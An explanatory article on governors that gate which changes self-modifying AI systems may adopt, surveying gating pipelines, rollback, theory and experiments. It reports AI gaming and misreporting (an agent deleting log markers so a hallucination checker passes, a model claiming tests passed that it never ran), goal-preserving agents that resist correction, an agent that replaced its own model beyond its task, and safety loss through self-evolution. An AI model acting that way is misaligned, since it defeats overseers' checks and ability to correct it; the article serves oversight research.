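# Governors for self-modifying learning systems: limiting which modules and changes a system may adopt

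## What a governor is and what it decides

A governor is the supervisory layer that decides which lasting changes a self-modifying learning system may adopt. These changes include new learned modules, edits to code or prompts, updates to a neural network's weights, and revisions of the training procedure. The word comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within preset bounds. Roboticists later applied it to software that restrains a robot.

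Programs that rewrite themselves long predate today's AI. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO generated, altered and tested its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) reports that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand, and so was in effect the governor. Research on governors tries to move some of that pruning into an explicit procedure, and to find out how far people can rely on that procedure when nobody reads every change.

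### A robot and its fourth module

Suppose a robot carries bins through a warehouse. It has three learned navigation modules, one each for open aisles, the crowded floor around the packing stations, and the loading dock. Each module is a neural network that turns camera and laser readings into steering and speed. The robot also has a braking controller, a short conventional program that stops the robot and that an engineer can check by reading it. Each night another program, the *proposer*, trains new networks on the day's logs. One morning it proposes a fourth module, which drives through narrow aisles faster than the open-aisle module does.

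Many things inside the robot change from second to second without counting as self-modification. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's durable configuration (its model, plus the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic) from the working state it discards when a task ends. The robot's estimate of a forklift's position is part of the working state, whereas the fourth module, once installed, is part of the durable configuration and will still be steering the robot next month.

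The *incumbent* is the current control system, which has three learned modules. The *candidate* is that system with a fourth module added. The *gate* is the rule that accepts or rejects the candidate. For example, the gate might accept the candidate if it shortens the average trip by 5% over 500 recorded routes and causes no additional near-collisions. The *governor* is the gate and everything around it, such as the list of approved modules, the test routes, the limits on which module may run where, the log of past decisions and the stored copy of the old version.

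### From proposal to rollback

The proposer submits its module for evaluation. The candidate drives in a simulator and on recorded routes, and then perhaps runs in shadow, computing steering commands from live sensor data while the incumbent drives. The gate checks the results against its rule. If the candidate passes, the governor commits it as the new incumbent. If the robot then starts clipping shelves, the governor rolls back to the stored version.

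Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built something close to this for a simulated robot whose manipulation skills come as installable, versioned modules. A new version must pass four checks. Applied to the warehouse example, they would test roughly whether the route planner can still call the module (interface), whether existing rules such as speed limits still constrain it (policy), whether it drives in unsafe or unexpected ways (behaviour), and whether the braking controller can still take over from it (recovery). A pipeline applies the checks in stages, from sandbox tests through a shadow run to gated activation, and monitoring continues afterwards.

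The researchers ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Installing every new version immediately gave 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the pipeline in place, task success was 67.4% and no unsafe activations occurred in any round. The governor therefore lowered task success by about five and a half points on this testbed. The sandbox missed about 40% of the upgrade regressions, which were found only in the shadow run. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which a module drifted after activation. It therefore failed about one time in five, which weakens the case for relaxing the gate because rollback is available. The absence of unsafe activations is weaker evidence about faults that nobody anticipated, because the faulty upgrades in the experiment included changed interfaces, widened permissions, unsafe behaviour and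 degraded recovery, which the four checks are designed to catch.

Software agents built on language models can go through the same cycle. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes itself a new rule of conduct after a failure. An external program, the gate, decides whether to keep the rule after the current episode. When possible, the gate replays up to three sessions that showed the failure and up to two that contain behaviour worth protecting, with the new rule in force. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule must raise its target measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no measure may drop by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

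Across 16 runs, this gate rejected 383 rules on replay evidence. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Some of the damage may be noise, since language-model agents usually behave differently from run to run, five sessions is a small sample, and the researchers did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result. Agents with the full system scored higher on task completion than agents without it in all 16 pairs, though the statistical interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The agents without it did not rewrite their rules at all, so the comparison does not isolate the gate's contribution.

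Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing a self-modification to Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which backtracked through a learner's changes to its own policy. Commit and rollback involve more than copying files when versions carry permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that an old version and its replacement may both hold live authority during the changeover. Their scheme shuts out the old version and activates the new one in a single indivisible step. It also ensures that rollback does not restore authority that has already been used. If the fourth module was allowed ten unsupervised night runs and used all ten, restoring an earlier copy would not allow ten more. The scheme's guarantees depend on demanding assumptions, including that every action passes through the check and that the records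 of descent are complete.

### Three kinds of decision

Some of the decisions the warehouse robot's governor makes are much easier to check than others. The easiest is the choice among modules already approved. When the robot turns a corner towards the packing stations, for example, the governor must decide whether the open-aisle module may keep driving, another module should take over, or the robot should stop. This choice is easy to check because there are only four options, including the brake, each has a test record, and the decision covers only the next few seconds. If there is doubt, the braking controller can serve as the *fallback controller*, the simple, trusted module that takes over when a learned one may not run.

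Admitting a new module is harder because it could be any of an enormous number of networks, rather than one from a short list, and it has no service record. The evaluator must predict how it will behave in lighting, crowds and aisle layouts that the tests didn't cover. The same is true of a mutation, an edit to a module already in service, because the module's record describes the network as it was before the edit.

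The evaluators also can't judge the new module alone. Three learned modules allow six handovers between them. A fourth raises the number to twelve, and any of the six new handovers might leave the robot moving too fast or too near a rack for the receiving module to cope. Tayebati and colleagues re-test the whole set of accepted rules for a similar reason, because rules that passed individually can do damage together. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a more dangerous version in agent software in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers. A plausible-looking skill can complete a harmful capability whose other parts the agent has already installed, and a scan of the new skill alone can miss this.

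Now suppose the proposer leaves the modules alone and suggests redefining a near-collision as anything under 20 centimetres, instead of the gate's current 40. This changes the governor itself. The robot drives exactly as before, but more candidates will pass from now on, including ones that nobody has built yet, so no test of the present robot can settle whether the change is safe. The gate normally checks changes, but here the gate is being changed, and if the amended rule is used to judge its own amendment, a lax rule will pass. Chen and colleagues raise a related problem with systems whose evaluator evolves along with the agent. A benchmark can record every committed update and still miss the drift, because the criterion that selected the updates has changed.

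Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration and may improve how the agent improves itself. The extreme case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of itself, including its own proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on persistent self-modifying agents, argues that nobody can safely govern such agents through "surfaces that are shallower than the layers doing the real work." This is more a framing of the problem than a finding, since the paper rests on a few concrete systems and a preliminary experiment.

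One response is to keep the governor outside the system's control. In Tayebati and colleagues' design, the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases or the record of past promotions, though they also assume the agent is not trying to get around these controls. Zhu and Wang rule out self-certification and require an independent grant for any new root of authority.

### Filtering actions and filtering changes

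"Governor" also has an established meaning in robotics that is easy to confuse with this one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech is generally credited with the first working example of machine ethics, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. This separate module intercepted commands from the targeting system. When a command involved lethal force, the module assembled the facts of the situation in logical form, compared them with a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed the action if it violated any of them.

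*Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) explains that designers keep governors separate because a small set of rules stays simple and predictable while the rest of the system grows too complex to analyse. The governor's job has expanded over time. Arkin's governor already chose weapons and release positions as well as vetoing targets. Some later designs simulate the consequences of several courses of action, and others send the planner back for more options if all the current ones leave a person at too much risk. The paper also reports an objection from Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield that putting ethics in one module, deliberately made easy to understand, creates a single point of failure and an obvious target for a hacker.

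GRACE, a recent descendant, leaves the core agent as it is and builds the governor around it (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, 2026). A moral module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible, the agent looks for the most useful action within those types, and a guard blocks anything outside them. In one example, a patient tells a therapy chatbot that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The chatbot does nothing because its rules protect private data, including his location. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the moral module gains a rule that puts preventing foreseeable harm above privacy. That correction is itself a lasting change to a governor, and the adviser has the final say over it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rules depends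 on the quality of the advice.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes ethical governors and similar mechanisms as judging individual actions or short plans. On the warehouse robot, such a filter would check each steering command and block any that was too fast near a person, whichever module had issued it. This protection covers even modules that nobody has tested well. But the fourth module could stay under the speed limit and still keep steering into narrow aisles until three robots blocked a fire exit. The filter would allow every command, because the fault is in the module's pattern of driving. A long test before installation would be more likely to expose it. Qin and colleagues therefore treat whether to admit a new version as a separate question from whether to permit an action, and their pipeline adds to action-level controls without replacing them.

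### Checking at admission and again in use

The survey by Chen and colleagues gives a general description of self-evolving agents that fits the robot fairly well. An agent's state has four parts: the model's parameters, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and the workflow that routes work among them. The agent works on a task and leaves a record. A proposal mechanism turns this record and feedback into a set of possible updates, and a selection rule picks one or none. An update step then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice, and the agent starts its next task in the resulting state. For the robot, the record is a day's driving, the feedback is delivery times and near-collisions, and the proposals come from the overnight training.

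This scheme selects updates using an estimate of each one's usefulness and a separate condition for whether the system has authority to adopt it. Chen and colleagues want the gate to apply the authority condition first and rank only the updates that pass by usefulness. For example, the fact that a module saves ten seconds a trip is no reason to let it drive among people. Passing the authority condition establishes only that an update complies with the controls in place at the time, and those controls may be incomplete.

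The survey calls for a safety check when the agent moves to its new state and another when it acts on what it has acquired, because permission to store something is not permission to act on it. If the robot logs that aisle 7 is clear, the entry is harmless as a record of one moment. But if a later summary turns the entry into a routing rule, robots will follow it into aisle 7 on the day it is full of pallets, even though logging the entry was not a mistake. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure.

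One remedy is to store a label with each item recording how much authority the item carries, and to check the label before acting. Chen and colleagues cite a test on AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark for this problem, in which predicted labels cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs in one selected pipeline. Success on authorized tasks barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. The test ended at the action, so it did not measure the repair of a memory that has already done harm.

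An approval can also become outdated. If the warehouse fits the robot with a cheaper laser scanner that reports half as often, the fourth module may still keep to its speed limit, but it was approved on tests that used the old scanner. The survey describes work by Zhang and Zhang on this problem, called authorization continuity: a change in the agent or its surroundings can void a permission even when the requested action stays within the permitted limit. Admission tests also cover only a sample of behaviour. Tayebati and colleagues say that their gate cannot detect damage to behaviour that the replayed sessions never exercised.

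Run-time checks alone can stop an action but leave its cause in place. The filter may block the fourth module's bad turn, but the module can attempt it again later. Removing the module may not be enough either. If the proposer has meanwhile trained a fifth module on the fourth one's logs, some of the bad driving may survive in the fifth. Chen and colleagues found that evidence on how to repair such successors remains sparse.

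## How unrestricted self-modification goes wrong

Designers need to know what an unrestricted system might do to itself before they can decide which changes to restrict. Theorists have worked this out for idealised agents, and the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its own future. Experimenters have also let software agents rewrite their code, memory and tools. In most of those experiments, the damage was a side effect of the agent getting better at some task.

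### Scoring a future with a different goal

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its own goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. This would give designers less reason to worry about self-modification, but *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in one particular way.

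At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world, such as a chess move. It also chooses what will guide it from the next step on, which is a policy (the rule that turns its history into actions) in one version of the model and a utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) in the other. The agent can always keep the one it has. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 gives each later step less weight, so the total discounted utility is at most 1/(1−γ). The researchers judge the agent by its original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want.

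Suppose the warehouse robot is such an agent, with γ = 0.9 per day. A day of deliveries is worth 0.6, so working indefinitely is worth 0.6/(1−0.9) = 6. The robot has two options. It can keep its goal, or it can rewrite the goal so that every day counts as 1 whatever happens, after which it stands in a corner and delivers nothing. Three kinds of agent would score the options like this:

| Kind of agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
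|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keep |

A hedonistic agent scores each future day with the goal it will have on that day. If its original goal is to make deliveries, it rewrites the goal so that even idle days score 1, and then stops delivering. Better foresight would not help, because the agent would still score the idle days it foresees with the new goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1. Playing well then no longer increases its utility, and in the worst case it acts only to survive and to prevent anyone from changing it back.

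An ignorant agent scores the future with its current goal, but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions even after it modifies itself. It therefore expects 6 from both options and may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current goal, but it predicts how it would behave after the change. It foresees that changing the goal would leave the robot idle, so it keeps the goal.

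Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, at least along the course of events its own actions produce. If the present policy is optimal by the original goal, it will not install a successor that acts worse by that goal after some possible observation, because that would lower the value of the present choice. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later one. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied similar agents in 2011, including an equivalent of the realistic way of scoring the future, and Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

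Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, even a mistaken one. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal. If its goal is supposed to develop as it learns, it will prefer to switch the learning off. It may also leave its goal alone and tamper with its inputs, for instance by altering the chessboard program to report wins. Ring and Orseau modelled this problem separately. Such an agent's own proposals to change its goal would pose little risk, but the agent would have a reason to obstruct a new goal that a governor had approved.

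### Small errors that grow

This proof assumes an agent that always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose initial choice has an expected value below the optimum by at most a small amount, ε. As in the earlier model, the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification. Nobody outside the agent corrects its mistakes.

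Discounting lets the small error grow. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can choose successors that lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, until the loss reaches the maximum of 1/(1−γ). For the warehouse robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (a sixth of one day's deliveries), the bound allows a loss of about 1 by day 23. By day 40 the bound has passed 6, so the robot could lose the whole value of its future work, which still counts as no more than 0.1 on day one.

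Other imperfections do not compound like this. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. These agents lose value, but the maximum loss stays the same over time. For instance, if the utility function is wrong by at most ε per step, the worst loss is 2ε/(1−γ) at any time. Such an agent will not install a successor that it judges to be worse, and its judgement is nearly correct, so its errors do not grow from one version to the next.

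The result undermines the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals, since an almost perfectly rational agent may not protect them at all in the long run. It is a worst-case result and does not show that typical agents decay this fast. Somebody who really cares less about later years has lost only ε. But designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then the later losses matter in full. The same arithmetic would apply to a gate that accepted a chain of successors because the agent's own discounted estimate of the loss was small.

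### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working system that rewrites part of itself. It is named after the theoretical Gödel machine, but it tests its changes on benchmarks and doesn't try to prove that they are beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one simple coding agent made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent edits the Python code around the model, including the tools and the order in which it does its work, but the model's weights stay fixed.

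In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and less likely if it already has many working offspring, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent tries ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, goes on to a larger set. The admission rule is very loose, since any agent that runs and can still edit a codebase joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system tolerates bad changes because a failed agent does not replace its parent, which remains available for another attempt.

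After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included an editing tool that replaced selected text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. Not all of the improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, but the Polyglot agent scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original.

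Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. These are the best scores, with Polyglot measured on a subset of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

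The version without an archive made hardly any progress, because each poor edit made the agent worse at making the next one. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The version that always edits the top scorer copies the method of *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), a parallel project whose agent went from 17% to 53% on its own sample of SWE-bench tasks. In the full system, two agents in the line leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that required an immediate gain at every step would have ended that line. The exact gaps between the versions are uncertain, because the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

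The method assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself. A group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology disagrees, arguing that a high-scoring agent may produce weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*. The group's system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore estimates how an agent's descendants will perform. If the group is right, a gate that checks only a candidate's own score will sometimes accept an agent whose descendants perform poorly.

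Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change their own code, but not the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The machine's procedure for proposing improvements was also specific to coding. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a successor in which the component that proposes changes can rewrite itself. This system's test score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The original machine scored close to zero outside programming unless people adapted it by hand. Keeping the improvement procedure fixed therefore makes a system less flexible, although it also leaves fewer things for a governor to check.

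### The missing log

Zhang and colleagues later gave the machine a different target, scoring agents on how well they prevented made-up tool use. When its input became very long, the underlying language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them.

The agent's code already wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A checker searched the model's ordinary text for these markers, which would appear there if the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached 1.67 through a series of changes that included deleting claimed tool results when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction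 to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though the problem of imitated tool calls remained.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not. But the checker relied on evidence produced by code that the agent could edit. A governor has to protect its sources of evidence as well as its own rule. A comment in the altered code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, so a hurried reviewer could have mistaken it for tidying up. The edit does not show whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. Either way, it would have raised the score, and a selection process that rewards the score will favour such edits.

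### Safety lost during ordinary learning

Self-modification can also make an agent less safe even without a safety target for it to game. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow while learning to do useful work, and called the unwanted results "misevolution".

In one memory experiment, a coding agent practised on software repairs for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without the summaries. The underlying model was the same in both cases, but the summaries lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that produced working harmful output from 0.6% to 20.6%.

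In the workflow experiment, an optimiser ran for 20 rounds, searching for a better way to organise a model's work on ordinary coding problems. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose among them, favouring detailed ones. When the request was harmful, a more detailed answer could also be more dangerous. A reviewer who inspected only the workflow's design would probably have found it harmless and approved it.

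Self-training made every model in the study less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Memory could cause a much more sudden failure. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, the agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Gradual and sudden failures need different checks. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one could let through a long series of small declines, so it also needs to compare candidates with the original. An occasional audit might catch a slow decline but miss a collapse until the agent had granted many refunds.

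The tool experiments tested agents' judgement more than their decline. In one, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and reuse it in a second task with a security risk. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In another, the researchers inserted malicious code into copies of popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the samples. Poor judgement about code is a bigger problem in a language model that can install the code as part of itself than in one that only answers questions, because each mistake lasts.

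Simple remedies helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in the workflow raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. The largest gain came from telling agents to assess a project's safety before packaging it, but even the most cautious model then refused only 69.0% of the malicious samples.

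Some of these figures are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will. In a further memory test, several leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. But the researchers wrote those 40 histories themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary experience would mislead an agent. The results also appear not to have been independently replicated. The experiments measured behaviour, which may not reveal some losses for a while. For example, growing capacity can remove the assurance that a system can learn reliably from its data, and a series of approved changes can strip away overlapping safeguards.

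### A repair that replaced the agent's own model

In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that an agent had changed itself while trying to fix something else. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes the test. Irregular put a coding agent in charge of an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. It told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the assistant handled the queries. The agent had full command-line access, but nobody told it to train or replace a model.

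The agent trained a modified version of the model behind the application and put it into service, leaving the application's code unchanged. Because the agent ran on the same model, it also replaced its own model. The new model could reproduce three of the six made-up pieces of private information that Irregular had planted in the training data. In a second test, a repair of the same kind removed a restriction that Irregular had trained into the model.

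Like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, the agent in this test altered itself during a task that didn't call for it. TechRadar doesn't report how often this happened or whether the agent recognised that it shared the model. But a governor can't rely on an agent to announce its self-modifications, because a rule that covered only requests labelled as changes to the agent would have missed this change, which looked like routine maintenance. The governor would have to control every route by which a new model can enter service.

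### How far disclosed systems go

These systems all work within limits that people set. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in their October 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). By "leads", the company means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

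Direct self-editing of weights is still at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them without any training. In eight sessions under the main procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The work has not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

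Outsiders can't easily tell how quickly laboratories are automating AI research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the laboratories have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas.

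## Setting the limits of permitted change

A designer who can't review every change can still decide in advance what the system may become. Before the warehouse robot's proposer makes its first change, the designer fixes the full set of driving rules that approved changes could ever produce. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives one reason to set limits this early. It proves that when proposals are unrestricted, no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because a candidate's behaviour may depend on the gate's own decision. If the designer limits the evaluation of each candidate and the number of proposals, a gate can check them all.

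In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked the narrower question of which limits allow a self-modifying system to keep learning reliably from data. Their answer depends only on the capacity of everything the system could become.

### Five kinds of change

The paper sorts self-modifications along five axes. On the warehouse robot they might look like this:

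| Axis | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | How the system trains | The proposer trains each network for twice as many steps |
| Representation | What kinds of rule it can express | Speed, once a straight-line function of distance, can now follow a curve |
| Architecture | How the parts connect | A steering network gains another layer |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Learning moves to a chip with a small, fixed memory |
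| Selection of changes | Which proposals the system tests and adopts | The robot tests the candidates with the largest promised time savings first |

A change of representation alters the set of available rules directly, and a change of architecture alters it indirectly because each network layout can compute only some rules. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse the two in the same way. The selection rule determines which sets of rules the system reaches.

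Changing the training algorithm doesn't change the set of rules available to the system, only which one it picks. Longer training can still make the system fit chance patterns in its data. For a common type of gradient training, the paper gives an upper bound on the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data. The bound depends on the sum of all the step sizes. If that sum stays fixed, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. It applies only when the training schedule doesn't depend on individual examples.

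Changing the substrate usually affects only speed, but a chip with a fixed number of internal states is an exception. Suppose it has to learn a cut-off among the whole numbers, such as the number of pallets above which an aisle counts as blocked. After enough different cases, the chip must return to an earlier state, and it then treats two histories alike even when they call for different cut-offs. A very small memory can therefore prevent the system from learning a simple kind of rule.

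### The reachable family and its capacity

The *reachable family* contains every rule the system could arrive at through the changes it may make. It depends on the gate as well as the proposer, because the system cannot adopt a rule that the gate would always reject.

*Capacity* measures how rich such a family is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the family's rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules of the form "slow down if a person is within k metres" have a VC dimension of 1. For any one distance, some values of k make the robot slow down and others don't, but for two distances, such as 2 and 5 metres, no value of k makes it slow down for the farther person but not the nearer one. A family of rules that compare a weighted sum of 49 sensor readings with a cut-off has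 a VC dimension of 50.

The paper's polynomial example shows how capacity can grow through a series of reasonable-looking changes. Suppose the robot predicts that an aisle will be blocked whenever a polynomial of the time of day is positive. With degree 0, the prediction is the same all day. With degree 1, it can switch once, and with degree k, it can switch up to k times. That is enough to label any k + 1 times of day in every possible way, so the VC dimension is k + 1.

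Each night the proposer suggests raising the polynomial's degree by one. The new family contains every rule in the old one, because the robot can set the extra coefficient to zero. The best fit to past records therefore never gets worse, and it usually improves because the extra coefficient lets the curve follow the records more closely. With 150 records at different times, a polynomial of degree 149 can match them all exactly, including any that somebody entered wrongly.

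At that point, a system that rewards only a closer fit gains nothing by continuing. Wang and colleagues prove that growth never stops if the system also rewards capacity, even slightly, and a suitable richer family is always available. New records could also restart growth, since the old curve would probably miss some of them. If the governor never sets a limit, the reachable family contains polynomials of every degree and its VC dimension is infinite, even though each polynomial has a finite degree and no single step looks dangerous.

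### The boundary theorem

The theorem uses a standard definition of learning called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A family of rules is PAC-learnable if, for any accuracy and confidence the designer chooses, some number of examples is enough to find a rule almost as good as the best one in the family. That number must be enough whatever process generates the examples, so theorists call the guarantee distribution-free.

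Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if its reachable family has a finite VC dimension.

To see why a finite dimension is enough, call it K and suppose the system has n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed error rate of every rule in the family lies within

ε = c√((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

of its true error rate, where c is a constant. The bound covers every rule at once, so it makes no difference which changes the system adopts or in what order. Whatever class of rules it ends up with, the rule with the lowest observed error is at most 2ε worse than the best in that class, and more data make ε as small as the designer likes.

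Conversely, suppose the dimension is infinite and the system has 1,000 examples. The reachable family must then contain rules that can label some set of 2,000 situations in every possible way. Suppose these situations are equally common and a coin toss decides the right answer for each. The learner has seen at most 1,000 of them and can only guess at the rest, so on average it will be wrong at least 25% of the time, even though some reachable rule gets everything right. The same argument works for any number of examples if we take twice as many situations, so no number of examples is enough.

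The limit has to apply to the whole reachable family. Suppose each candidate is a fixed list of squares on the warehouse map where the robot must slow down. A class that contains one list has a VC dimension of 0, since it gives each square only one label. A gate that capped every class at 0 would therefore approve any list. Yet on a map of 10,000 squares, the lists together can produce every possible labelling, so their union has a VC dimension of 10,000, and a larger map would raise it further.

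An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem as a limit on each class. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Wang and colleagues apply the limit to the union of the classes and warn that bounding each architecture does not guarantee a bound on the union. A designer can ensure such a bound by choosing one large family with a known capacity and allowing only changes that stay inside it.

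A software agent can also be limited to a finite family of plans. *Compiling Deterministic Structure into SLM Harnesses* (2026) does this by limiting the length of the plans, made up of prompts and code, that a teacher program may write for a small language model. For example, there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ prompts of up to 1,000 characters at 8 bits each. A finite family's VC dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its size, so the VC dimension of this family of prompts is at most about 8,000, however often the agent rewrites its prompt.

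### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for accepting changes, which they call Two-Gate. The starting system must already lie inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K. A candidate passes only if

- its error rate on the validation examples, which play no part in training, is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, and
- its whole class of rules lies inside the fixed family.

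Here ε is the largest likely gap between observed and true error, from the formula above, and τ is the minimum true improvement the designer requires. The rule includes 2ε because the test may understate the candidate's error by ε and overstate the incumbent's by ε. Even if both happen, the true error has still fallen by at least τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every change the gate accepts.

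The theorem doesn't give the value of c. Setting it to 1, with δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, a candidate would have to lower the observed error rate by this many percentage points:

| Cap K | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 45.9 | 15.2 | 5.5 |
| 8,000 | more than 100 | 57.6 | 18.9 |

In the first cell, ε = √((50 + 3.0)/10,000) = 0.073, and 2 × 0.073 + 0.01 = 0.156. If the robot's predictions about blocked aisles are wrong 20% of the time, the gate would reject a candidate that cut the error rate to 10%. With a million examples, it would accept a cut to 17%. The bottom row is for the 1,000-character prompts, for which 10,000 examples could never justify a change.

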